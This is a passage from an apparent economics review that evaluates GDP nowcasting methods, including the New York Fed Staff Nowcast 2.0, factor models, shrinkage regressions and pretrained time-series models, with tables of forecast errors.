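Before the pandemic, the new features made little difference. On the day before release, the typical error was about 1.1 percentage points for version 2.0 and 1.2 for the old version. Measured against the BEA's third estimate, which incorporates more data, the mean squared error of the final nowcast rises from 1.3 to 2.1 for version 2.0 and from 1.5 to 2.5 for the old version.

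After the pandemic, the typical error of the final nowcast was 2.8 percentage points, and the last four weeks of data made the nowcasts less accurate. But the sample covers only ten quarters, and the first quarter of 2022 alone accounts for 39% of the squared error. The final nowcast of growth for that quarter was 4.1%, and the first official figure was −1.4%.

Almuzara and colleagues do not compare the nowcasts with an autoregression or with professional forecasters, but their published figures allow a comparison with constant growth. In the same ten quarters, predicting 2% every time would have given an MSE of 9.0, and predicting 3% an MSE of 7.9. The model's final nowcasts had an MSE of 7.7, so they were barely more accurate than a constant 3%, though nobody could have known in advance that 3% was a good choice.

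The paper excludes the second and third quarters from its 2020 results but gives the full weekly path of the nowcast for both. The simulated nowcast for the second quarter fell from 1.4% to −2.2% on 3 April and to −16.4% two weeks later. After the April employment data it dropped to −143.1%, which is impossible because an annualised rate of −100% means output is zero. It had recovered to about −36.5% just before the BEA's release, much closer to the official −32.9% than the figures the bank had issued at the time.

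This success relies on hindsight. In the reconstruction, the COVID factor starts on 1 April 2020 and ends in September. A forecaster in April 2020 could not have known that the model would need an extra factor, or for how long. Almuzara and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are newer than the quarters they tested and call the results "historical reconstructions".

The probability bands were also much too narrow. In the final nowcast for the second quarter, the band meant to contain growth with 68% probability was 2.8 points wide, or about 1.4 points on either side. The error was about 3.6 points. For the third quarter, the final band was 2.7 points wide and the error was 8.2 points.

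### Forecasts actually issued

Version 2.0's public record starts with the third quarter of 2023. The next table compares some of the bank's published nowcasts with revised official growth figures. The nowcasts come from different stages of the quarter, so their errors are not directly comparable with the simulated ones.

| Quarter | Nowcast issued | Official growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, third | 2.1% (19 September) | 4.4% |
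| 2025, fourth | 2.7% (after the third-quarter GDP release) | 0.5% |
| 2026, first | 2.1% to 2.4% (by the end of April) | 2.1% |
| 2026, second | 2.7% to 2.8% (by the end of April) | 2.2% |

The 2025 nowcasts appear in investingLive's *New York Fed GDP Nowcast edges higher to 2.1%* (2025) and 4lights' *GDP Nowcast*, and the official figures for that year are in BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). Economist Writing Every Day's *GDP Forecasts for the First Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that a drop in government spending held down fourth-quarter growth, and that all four of the forecasts the economist Jeremy Horpedahl follows were well above 2%. The drop plausibly explains the Staff Nowcast's large miss that quarter, since none of its monthly series measures federal spending directly.

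Horpedahl also compares forecasts for 14 quarters since 2023 with the latest GDP figures. EconoTimes' *Horpedahl Puts U.S. Third-Quarter 2026 GDP Growth Near 3.2%* (2026) calls the New York model "generally a weaker predictor". Prices on the betting market Kalshi had the lowest average error, just ahead of the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. The average of those two was off by 0.68 points, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *What Will the GDP Report Say Tomorrow?*. Kalshi, the survey or a St. Louis Fed model was best or tied for best in 12 of the quarters, so the New York model was the sole best in at most two.

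Bettors and economists have an advantage because they can read the Staff Nowcast before making their own forecasts. The bank also issued no nowcasts for the first two of the 14 quarters. Still, this comparison shows no sign that the redesigned model beats professional forecasters.

The official growth estimate that nowcasts try to predict can itself change substantially, as it did for the third quarter of 2026. Chinn (2026), in *GDPNow Goes Gangbusters*, observed that in mid-September the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model put growth at 5.1%, while the New York nowcast was much lower and closer to professional forecasts. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reported that in November the BEA revised its estimate up by 0.9 percentage points to 4.3%. That revision is nearly as large as the model's typical final error before the pandemic.

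### Which features improve nowcasts

Version 2.0 changed many things at once, so its record cannot show which changes helped. *Bells and Whistles of Nowcasting Models* (García-Albán and González-Astudillo, 2026) tested four features, separately and together, in a Bayesian factor model of 25 US series. Three were described above: stochastic volatility, time-varying long-run growth and an outlier term that multiplies the shocks. The fourth, which the paper calls dynamic heterogeneity, lets each monthly indicator respond to the factor with a lag, as in Geweke's original model.

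Lagged responses matter because some indicators trail the economy. Suppose an employment series depends entirely on last month's factor, which has an autocorrelation of 0.7. If April's factor was −3, May's employment figure is also −3 and adds no new information about May. A model that allows only same-month responses would estimate a loading of 0.7 and predict −2.1 for May's factor and −1.47 for employment. It would then treat the −1.53 difference between actual and predicted employment as a sign that May was unexpectedly weak.

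Four features that can each be on or off give 16 models. To measure one feature's effect, García-Albán and González-Astudillo compare the eight pairs of models that differ only in that feature:

$$C=\frac18\sum_{c=1}^{8}\left[\ln L_{c}^{on}-\ln L_{c}^{off}\right].$$

Here L is the loss for a given quarter and forecast horizon, and c indexes the settings of the other three features. They average C over seven horizons and the 40 quarters from 2015 through 2024. They estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap that resamples quarters, keeping each quarter's seven forecasts together.

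They use this formula for squared errors and for the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the accuracy of the whole forecast distribution. For the tails, they use a quantile score without logarithms. For a forecast of the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 times the gap between growth and the forecast when growth is above the forecast, and 0.1 times the gap when growth is below it.

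| Feature | Squared error | CRPS | Tail scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagged responses | 16.8% lower | 7.6% lower | 6.2% lower at the 90th percentile |
| Stochastic volatility | Lower before the pandemic, inconsistent overall | Lower in some periods | Lower in some periods |
| Time-varying growth | 13.3% lower, but imprecise | No gain | 3–4% higher in the lower tail |
| Outlier term | No gain | No gain | Over 20% lower in the upper tail, but imprecise |

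Lagged responses were the only feature that consistently improved point, density and tail forecasts. Their gains, like those from stochastic volatility, were most noticeable before the pandemic. Time-varying growth helped point forecasts most after the pandemic. The outlier term did not clearly improve point or density forecasts even during the pandemic, when it seems most suitable. Its only apparent benefit in that period was to upper-tail forecasts, and it made their scores worse afterwards.

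Because these percentages are based on logarithms, cutting an error from 20 points to 10 counts the same as cutting one from 0.2 to 0.1. The pandemic quarters therefore have far less influence than they would on an ordinary MSE. This makes the averages more stable, but it also means the 16.8% is not equivalent to a relative MSE of 0.83. The test also used pseudo-real-time data and covered only a short pandemic period, so it provides little evidence on how outlier terms perform in a crisis.

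The Staff Nowcast allows for differences in timing between series, the most useful feature, only indirectly. Its factors can affect one another with a lag, so the labour factor can trail the global one. But each series responds to its factors in the same month, so two labour series cannot respond to the same factor at different times.

The evidence for lagged responses fits earlier work by Antolín-Díaz, Drechsel and Petrella (2024), whose methods in *Advances in nowcasting economic activity* influenced version 2.0. Their model combines lagged responses with fat-tailed shocks, which produce extreme values more often than normally distributed shocks do. In real-time tests, it predicted US GDP growth better than benchmark models and professional forecasters. Those tests evaluated the full model, and García-Albán and González-Astudillo's experiment suggests that the lagged responses may account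 for much of its advantage.

### Score-driven factors for heavy tails

Barigozzi and D'Innocenzo (2026), in *High-Dimensional Approximate Factor Models with Score-Driven Dynamics*, take a different approach to extreme observations. They first estimate the factors by principal components, then let the size of each surprise determine how much it changes the prediction for the following month. With one factor, the equations are

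$$F_t=m_t+v_t,\qquad m_{t+1}=\phi m_t+k\,w_t(F_t-m_t),$$

$$w_t=\frac{1}{1+(F_t-m_t)^2/(\nu\sigma^2)}.$$

Here $m_t$ is the prediction for month t, $v_t$ is the surprise and σ is its scale. The surprise follows a Student's t distribution, whose tails are heavier when the parameter ν is small. The model is called "score-driven" because the weight $w_t$ comes from the score, the derivative of the log-likelihood. As ν grows, the weight approaches 1 and the model becomes an ordinary linear one.

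With ν = 5 and σ = 1, the weight reduces a surprise of 1 to 0.83 and a surprise of 3 to 1.07. A surprise of 20 becomes 0.25, so it changes the prediction less than a surprise of 1. This protects the forecast from an isolated extreme month, but it could be a drawback at the start of a real collapse. Version 2.0 can do the opposite by treating a large movement across many series as a larger factor shock.

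Barigozzi and D'Innocenzo also give a version in which the variance changes over time. When the variance is 1, a factor value of 20 gives an adjustment term of 399 in an ordinary linear update, but only about 5 in the Student's t version with ν = 5. The variance depends only on past factor values and has no random shock of its own, unlike in a stochastic volatility model, so a forecaster can calculate the likelihood directly instead of simulating it.

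They prove that the parameter estimates are consistent as the numbers of series and dates grow, and construct prediction intervals that do not depend on how one rotates the factors. The first step still uses ordinary principal components, which an extreme month can distort. Their theory requires tails that are not too heavy, and a Student's t distribution with ν slightly above 4 meets this requirement. Their simulations support the estimator but do not show whether it would improve forecasts of GDP growth.

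## Factor models against other methods for many predictors

Unlike an autoregression, a factor forecast uses data on many other series and assumes that a few factors contain everything in those series that helps to predict growth. Comparing factor models with other methods that use the same panel shows how much that assumption matters. For output, it seems to matter little. The forecaster needs some restriction, but quite different restrictions give similar accuracy. In the 46 pooled studies, other large-panel methods were about 1% more accurate than factor models on average.

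### A weight for every component

A five-factor forecast uses the first five of a panel's many principal components and drops the rest. Stock and Watson (2012), in *Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors*, asked whether forecasters would do better to keep more components and shrink their coefficients towards zero.

Because principal components are uncorrelated, the least-squares coefficient on one doesn't depend on which others are in the regression. With the components $P_{it}$ scaled to have variance 1, a forecast of the next value can be written as

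$$\hat y_{T+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi_i\,\hat\delta_i\,P_{iT},\qquad 0\le\psi_i\le1,$$

where $\hat\delta_i$ is the least-squares coefficient and $\psi_i$ is a weight. Least squares gives every component a weight of 1. A five-factor forecast gives the first five a weight of 1 and the others 0.

Stock and Watson prove that several other methods take the same form in large samples, with weights that depend on each coefficient's t-statistic. A pretest keeps a component only if the absolute value of its t-statistic exceeds a threshold. Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregation, repeats the pretest on many resampled datasets and averages the results. Bayesian model averaging combines models that include different components, giving more weight to the more probable models. The table shows the weights from a pretest and from bagging, both with a threshold of 1.96.

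| t-statistic | Pretest | Bagging |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 3.0 | 1 | 0.93 |

A tiny change in the data can switch a component on or off in a pretest, while bagging changes its weight gradually.

These methods can find a useful component anywhere in the ranking, including one ranked too low to be included in a factor forecast. But useless components can also have large t-statistics by chance. Among 50 useless components, two or three would typically pass a threshold of 1.96.

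### The test on 143 series

Stock and Watson forecast 143 quarterly American series from 1985 to 2008 in a pseudo out-of-sample test. For each forecast, they used the latest 100 quarters and extracted 50 components from 109 disaggregated series. They first removed what four lags of the target explained, so every method builds on an AR(4). They set the thresholds and other shrinkage parameters by cross-validation, which predicts each quarter from data that exclude it and its neighbours.

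The table gives median RMSEs relative to the five-factor forecast, so a value above 1 means the factor forecast was more accurate. The table covers 16 series for GDP and its components and 14 for industrial production and capacity utilisation.

| Method | GDP group, one quarter | GDP group, four quarters | Industrial group, one quarter | Industrial group, four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(4) | 1.029 | 0.981 | 1.028 | 0.953 |
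| Least squares, all 50 components | 1.107 | 1.045 | 1.182 | 1.068 |
| Pretest | 1.081 | 1.081 | 1.056 | 1.054 |
| Bagging | 1.046 | 1.039 | 1.031 | 1.011 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 1.032 | 1.033 | 1.031 | 1.008 |
| Logistic weights | 1.045 | 1.031 | 1.024 | 1.010 |

The factor forecast beat every other method that used the panel. Least squares on all 50 components did worse than the AR(4), which doesn't use the panel. Extra data can therefore make forecasts worse if the forecaster doesn't restrict how the model uses them.

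Factor forecasts compare less favorably with the AR(4). Stock and Watson's statement that the five-factor forecast improved on the autoregression for these groups even after 1985 holds one quarter ahead, but at four quarters the AR(4) was the most accurate method in the table. The exception among the real variables is unemployment, for which the AR(4)'s median RMSE was 22% higher than the factor forecast's at four quarters. Across all 143 series, the factor forecast beat the AR(4) for 85 at one quarter and only 53 at four.

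The differences between the large-panel methods are small, and Stock and Watson report no significance tests. Shrinkage may also have been at a disadvantage, because 100 quarters is a short sample for estimating its extra parameters. When Stock and Watson cross-validated over the full 1960–2008 sample, the median ratios were slightly below 1 instead of slightly above it. Those figures are biased towards shrinkage because they exclude the error from estimating its parameters. They conclude that the true ratio for a typical series is close to 1.

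The estimated weights help explain why. For total employment, the shrinkage methods gave substantial weight only to components with t-statistics above about 3.2. Nearly all of these were among the first few components, so the methods almost reproduced the factor forecast. But Bayesian model averaging put at least 90% of its squared weight on the first five components for only 26% of the series. For many others it spread the weight widely, but this rarely improved the forecasts.

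### Ridge regression and factors

Ridge regression applies shrinkage to the original series. It chooses the coefficients to minimise

$$\sum_{t}\left(y_{t+h}-\beta'X_t\right)^2+\kappa\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i^2,$$

where κ sets the penalty on large coefficients. The same forecast results from a Bayesian regression whose prior is that every coefficient is probably close to zero. De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008), in *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*, showed how closely this method resembles a factor forecast.

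Consider one principal component before rescaling, with variance d (its eigenvalue) and covariance c with the target. Its least-squares coefficient is c/d. With T observations, the penalty adds v = κ/T to the denominator, making the coefficient c/(d + v). Ridge regression therefore multiplies the least-squares coefficient by

$$\frac{d}{d+v}.$$

Coefficients on components that explain much of the panel's variance shrink only a little, while those on minor components shrink most of the way to zero. The proportion by which each coefficient shrinks doesn't depend on the variable being forecast, unlike the weights in Stock and Watson's test.

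In the earlier example of 100 series with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, the common factor's eigenvalue is 30.7 and the other 99 eigenvalues are each 0.7. The table compares three forecasts, using v = 5 for ridge regression. The last column is the sum of the squared weights, which measures how much estimation error enters the forecast. A regression with two unshrunk coefficients would have a sum of 2.

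| Forecast | Weight on the factor | Weight on each other component | Estimation noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| One factor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ridge regression | 0.86 | 0.12 | 2.2 |

Ridge regression uses all 100 components but is only about as noisy as a regression on two components. However, it also shrinks the useful coefficient by 14%.

The penalty v has to grow with the number of series. With 1,000 such series and v still at 5, the noise would rise to 16, because 999 small weights add up. Raising v to 50 would reduce the noise to 0.9 and leave the factor's weight at 0.86.

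De Mol and colleagues prove that ridge forecasts converge to the best linear forecast from the panel if the factors affect series throughout the panel and κ grows in proportion to $NT^{1/2+\delta}$, for some δ between 0 and 1/2. At that rate, v grows more slowly than the factors' eigenvalues, so the weights on the factors approach 1. The result allows any pattern of correlation among the parts of the series that the factors don't explain, whereas the theory for principal components requires that correlation to be weak, but the proven rate of convergence is slower than the one for principal components.

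De Mol and colleagues also compared the methods on 131 monthly American series, forecasting industrial production 12 months ahead from ten-year windows of data. The table gives mean squared errors relative to a forecast of constant growth. The lasso, which keeps only a few series, used ten here.

| Method | 1971–2002 | 1971–84 | 1985–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten principal components | 0.54 | 0.34 | 1.13 |
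| Ridge regression, κ = 292 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 1.03 |
| Lasso, ten series | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1.07 |

The ridge forecasts had a correlation of 0.93 with those from ten principal components but were much smoother, with a variance 0.39 times that of actual growth, compared with 0.97 for principal components. This smoothness probably explains why ridge regression lost less after 1985. The result doesn't depend on one particular penalty, since values of κ from 64 to 1,141 all gave ratios between 0.56 and 0.64 for the whole period.

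Before 1985 all three methods forecast well, but afterwards none of them beat a forecast of constant growth. Replacing the factors with ridge regression or the lasso would therefore not have prevented the loss of accuracy. In D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico's very similar test, a plain autoregression had a ratio of 0.98 in the later period, better than any of the three methods.

### Keeping only a few series

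The lasso replaces the squared coefficients in the ridge penalty with their absolute values, which makes many coefficients exactly zero. Suppose two uncorrelated predictors have least-squares coefficients of 0.50 and 0.08. A lasso that shrinks each by up to 0.10 leaves 0.40 and 0, while a ridge regression that multiplies both by 0.8 leaves 0.40 and 0.064.

A forecast from ten named series may be no easier to interpret than one from ten factors, because the selection of series can be unstable. De Mol and colleagues found that the lasso selected different series at the start and end of their test, although usually from the same economic categories. When two employment series are nearly identical, random variation can determine which one the lasso selects. Either one represents the same common movement, so the selected series can still forecast well.

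De Mol and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between the lasso and principal-components forecasts of industrial production, but this figure is doubtful because they report the same seven correlations, one for each number of series, for consumer prices. One of the two sets is probably a copying error.

The lasso assumes from the outset that most coefficients are zero. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, instead let the data determine how many series to include and how much to shrink their coefficients. In their model, each coefficient follows

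$$\beta_i\sim\begin{cases}N(0,\sigma^2\gamma^2)&\text{with probability }q,\\0&\text{with probability }1-q,\end{cases}$$

where σ² is the variance of the forecasting error. A small q means that few series matter, and a small γ² means strong shrinkage of those that do. Setting q to 1 gives ridge regression. Before seeing the data, the model treats all values of q as equally likely.

For monthly growth in American industrial production, with 130 predictors and data from February 1960 to December 2014, the most likely value of q was about 0.23, or about 30 series. The data did not identify which 30. No series was clearly irrelevant, and many different combinations fitted about equally well.

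This is to be expected in a panel full of near-duplicate series. If two series contain the same information and a model needs only one, each will appear in about half of the good models. The best forecast averages over those models and so uses both series. In out-of-sample tests, the flexible model also forecast better than sparse models on all six of the study's datasets, which come from macroeconomics, microeconomics and finance.

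In simulations, Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri found that their method can wrongly favour a large model when a few useful series are highly correlated with many useless ones. Their evidence is also limited to growth over a single month, rather than a year. And a forecast from one factor uses only one component but still draws on every series, because the factor averages the whole panel. The results therefore support using many series, but they don't show that factors are the best way to combine them.

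### Recent contests

Attolico (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, compared many methods for nowcasting Singapore's GDP growth, using about 70 variables from 1990 to mid-2023. The benchmarks were a random walk, an AR(3) and a dynamic factor model. Penalised regressions such as ridge and lasso, neural networks, and methods that compress the panel typically had errors 40% to 60% smaller than the benchmarks', and combining the best models reduced the errors further.

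These gains are far larger than any in Stock and Watson's test, but they are not clear evidence against factors, because one of the successful compression methods was a regression on principal components, which is itself a factor forecast. Its advantage over the dynamic factor model must come from how each model was specified and estimated. The evaluation covers only 26 quarters, from 2017 to 2023, so the pandemic strongly affects the averages. As in the euro-area contest, part of the gain over the autoregression probably comes from using data on the quarter being forecast.

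*Forecasting in small open emerging economies* compared methods for forecasting inflation on Thai data and found that factor models did best at short horizons and shrinkage regressions at longer ones. This ranking may not hold for output.

### Pretrained time-series models

Pretrained time-series models are a newer alternative that needs no panel. They are neural networks that learn from huge collections of series in many fields, then forecast a new series from its own past without further training. Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, tested Amazon's Chronos, Nixtla's TimeGPT and Salesforce's Moirai model families on New Zealand's GDP.

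They compared a Moirai model with two that the Reserve Bank of New Zealand uses, a factor model and a boosting model, which adds up many small corrections. Both of the bank's models use many indicators. The table gives RMSEs, in percentage points, for quarterly growth from the first quarter of 2009 to the first quarter of 2019. The p-values come from Diebold–Mariano tests against an ARIMA model, a generalised autoregression.

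| Model | RMSE | p-value against ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai | 0.27 | 0.001 |
| Boosting | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Factor model | 0.63 | 0.49 |

Over these 41 quarters, the factor model's forecast accuracy did not differ significantly from the ARIMA model's. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues conclude that Moirai performed on a par with the bank's models, but the p-values are from tests of each model against ARIMA, not of Moirai against the bank's models. At face value, Moirai's MSE was 82% lower than the factor model's.

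Such a large advantage is suspicious for a model that uses only past GDP growth. The pandemic results are even stranger. In one-quarter-ahead forecasts of annual growth in goods-producing industries for 2020–22, Moirai had an RMSE of 3.8 points, against 11.0 for the ARIMA model, even though nobody could have predicted a lockdown from the series' past values.

One possible explanation is that Moirai's training data included the outcomes it was tested on. Its training archive includes economic and financial series, and Jetwiriyanon and colleagues acknowledge that the training data of all three families may contain series from their test. A fault in the test that exposed the target to the model could also explain the result. In addition, the bank made its forecasts in real time, while Moirai used data published later. For annual GDP growth over 1999–2024, neither of the other two families, Chronos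 and TimeGPT, was significantly better than ARIMA at the 5% level.

Training on artificial data avoids this kind of leakage. *LGB+* (2026) includes TabPFN among its methods for forecasting GDP growth. This model was pretrained on synthetic tables, so it could not have memorised the growth figures. For models trained on real series, the safest test uses only quarters after the training data end. If those data ran to the end of 2024, the test would cover only seven quarters of American growth up to the third quarter of 2026.
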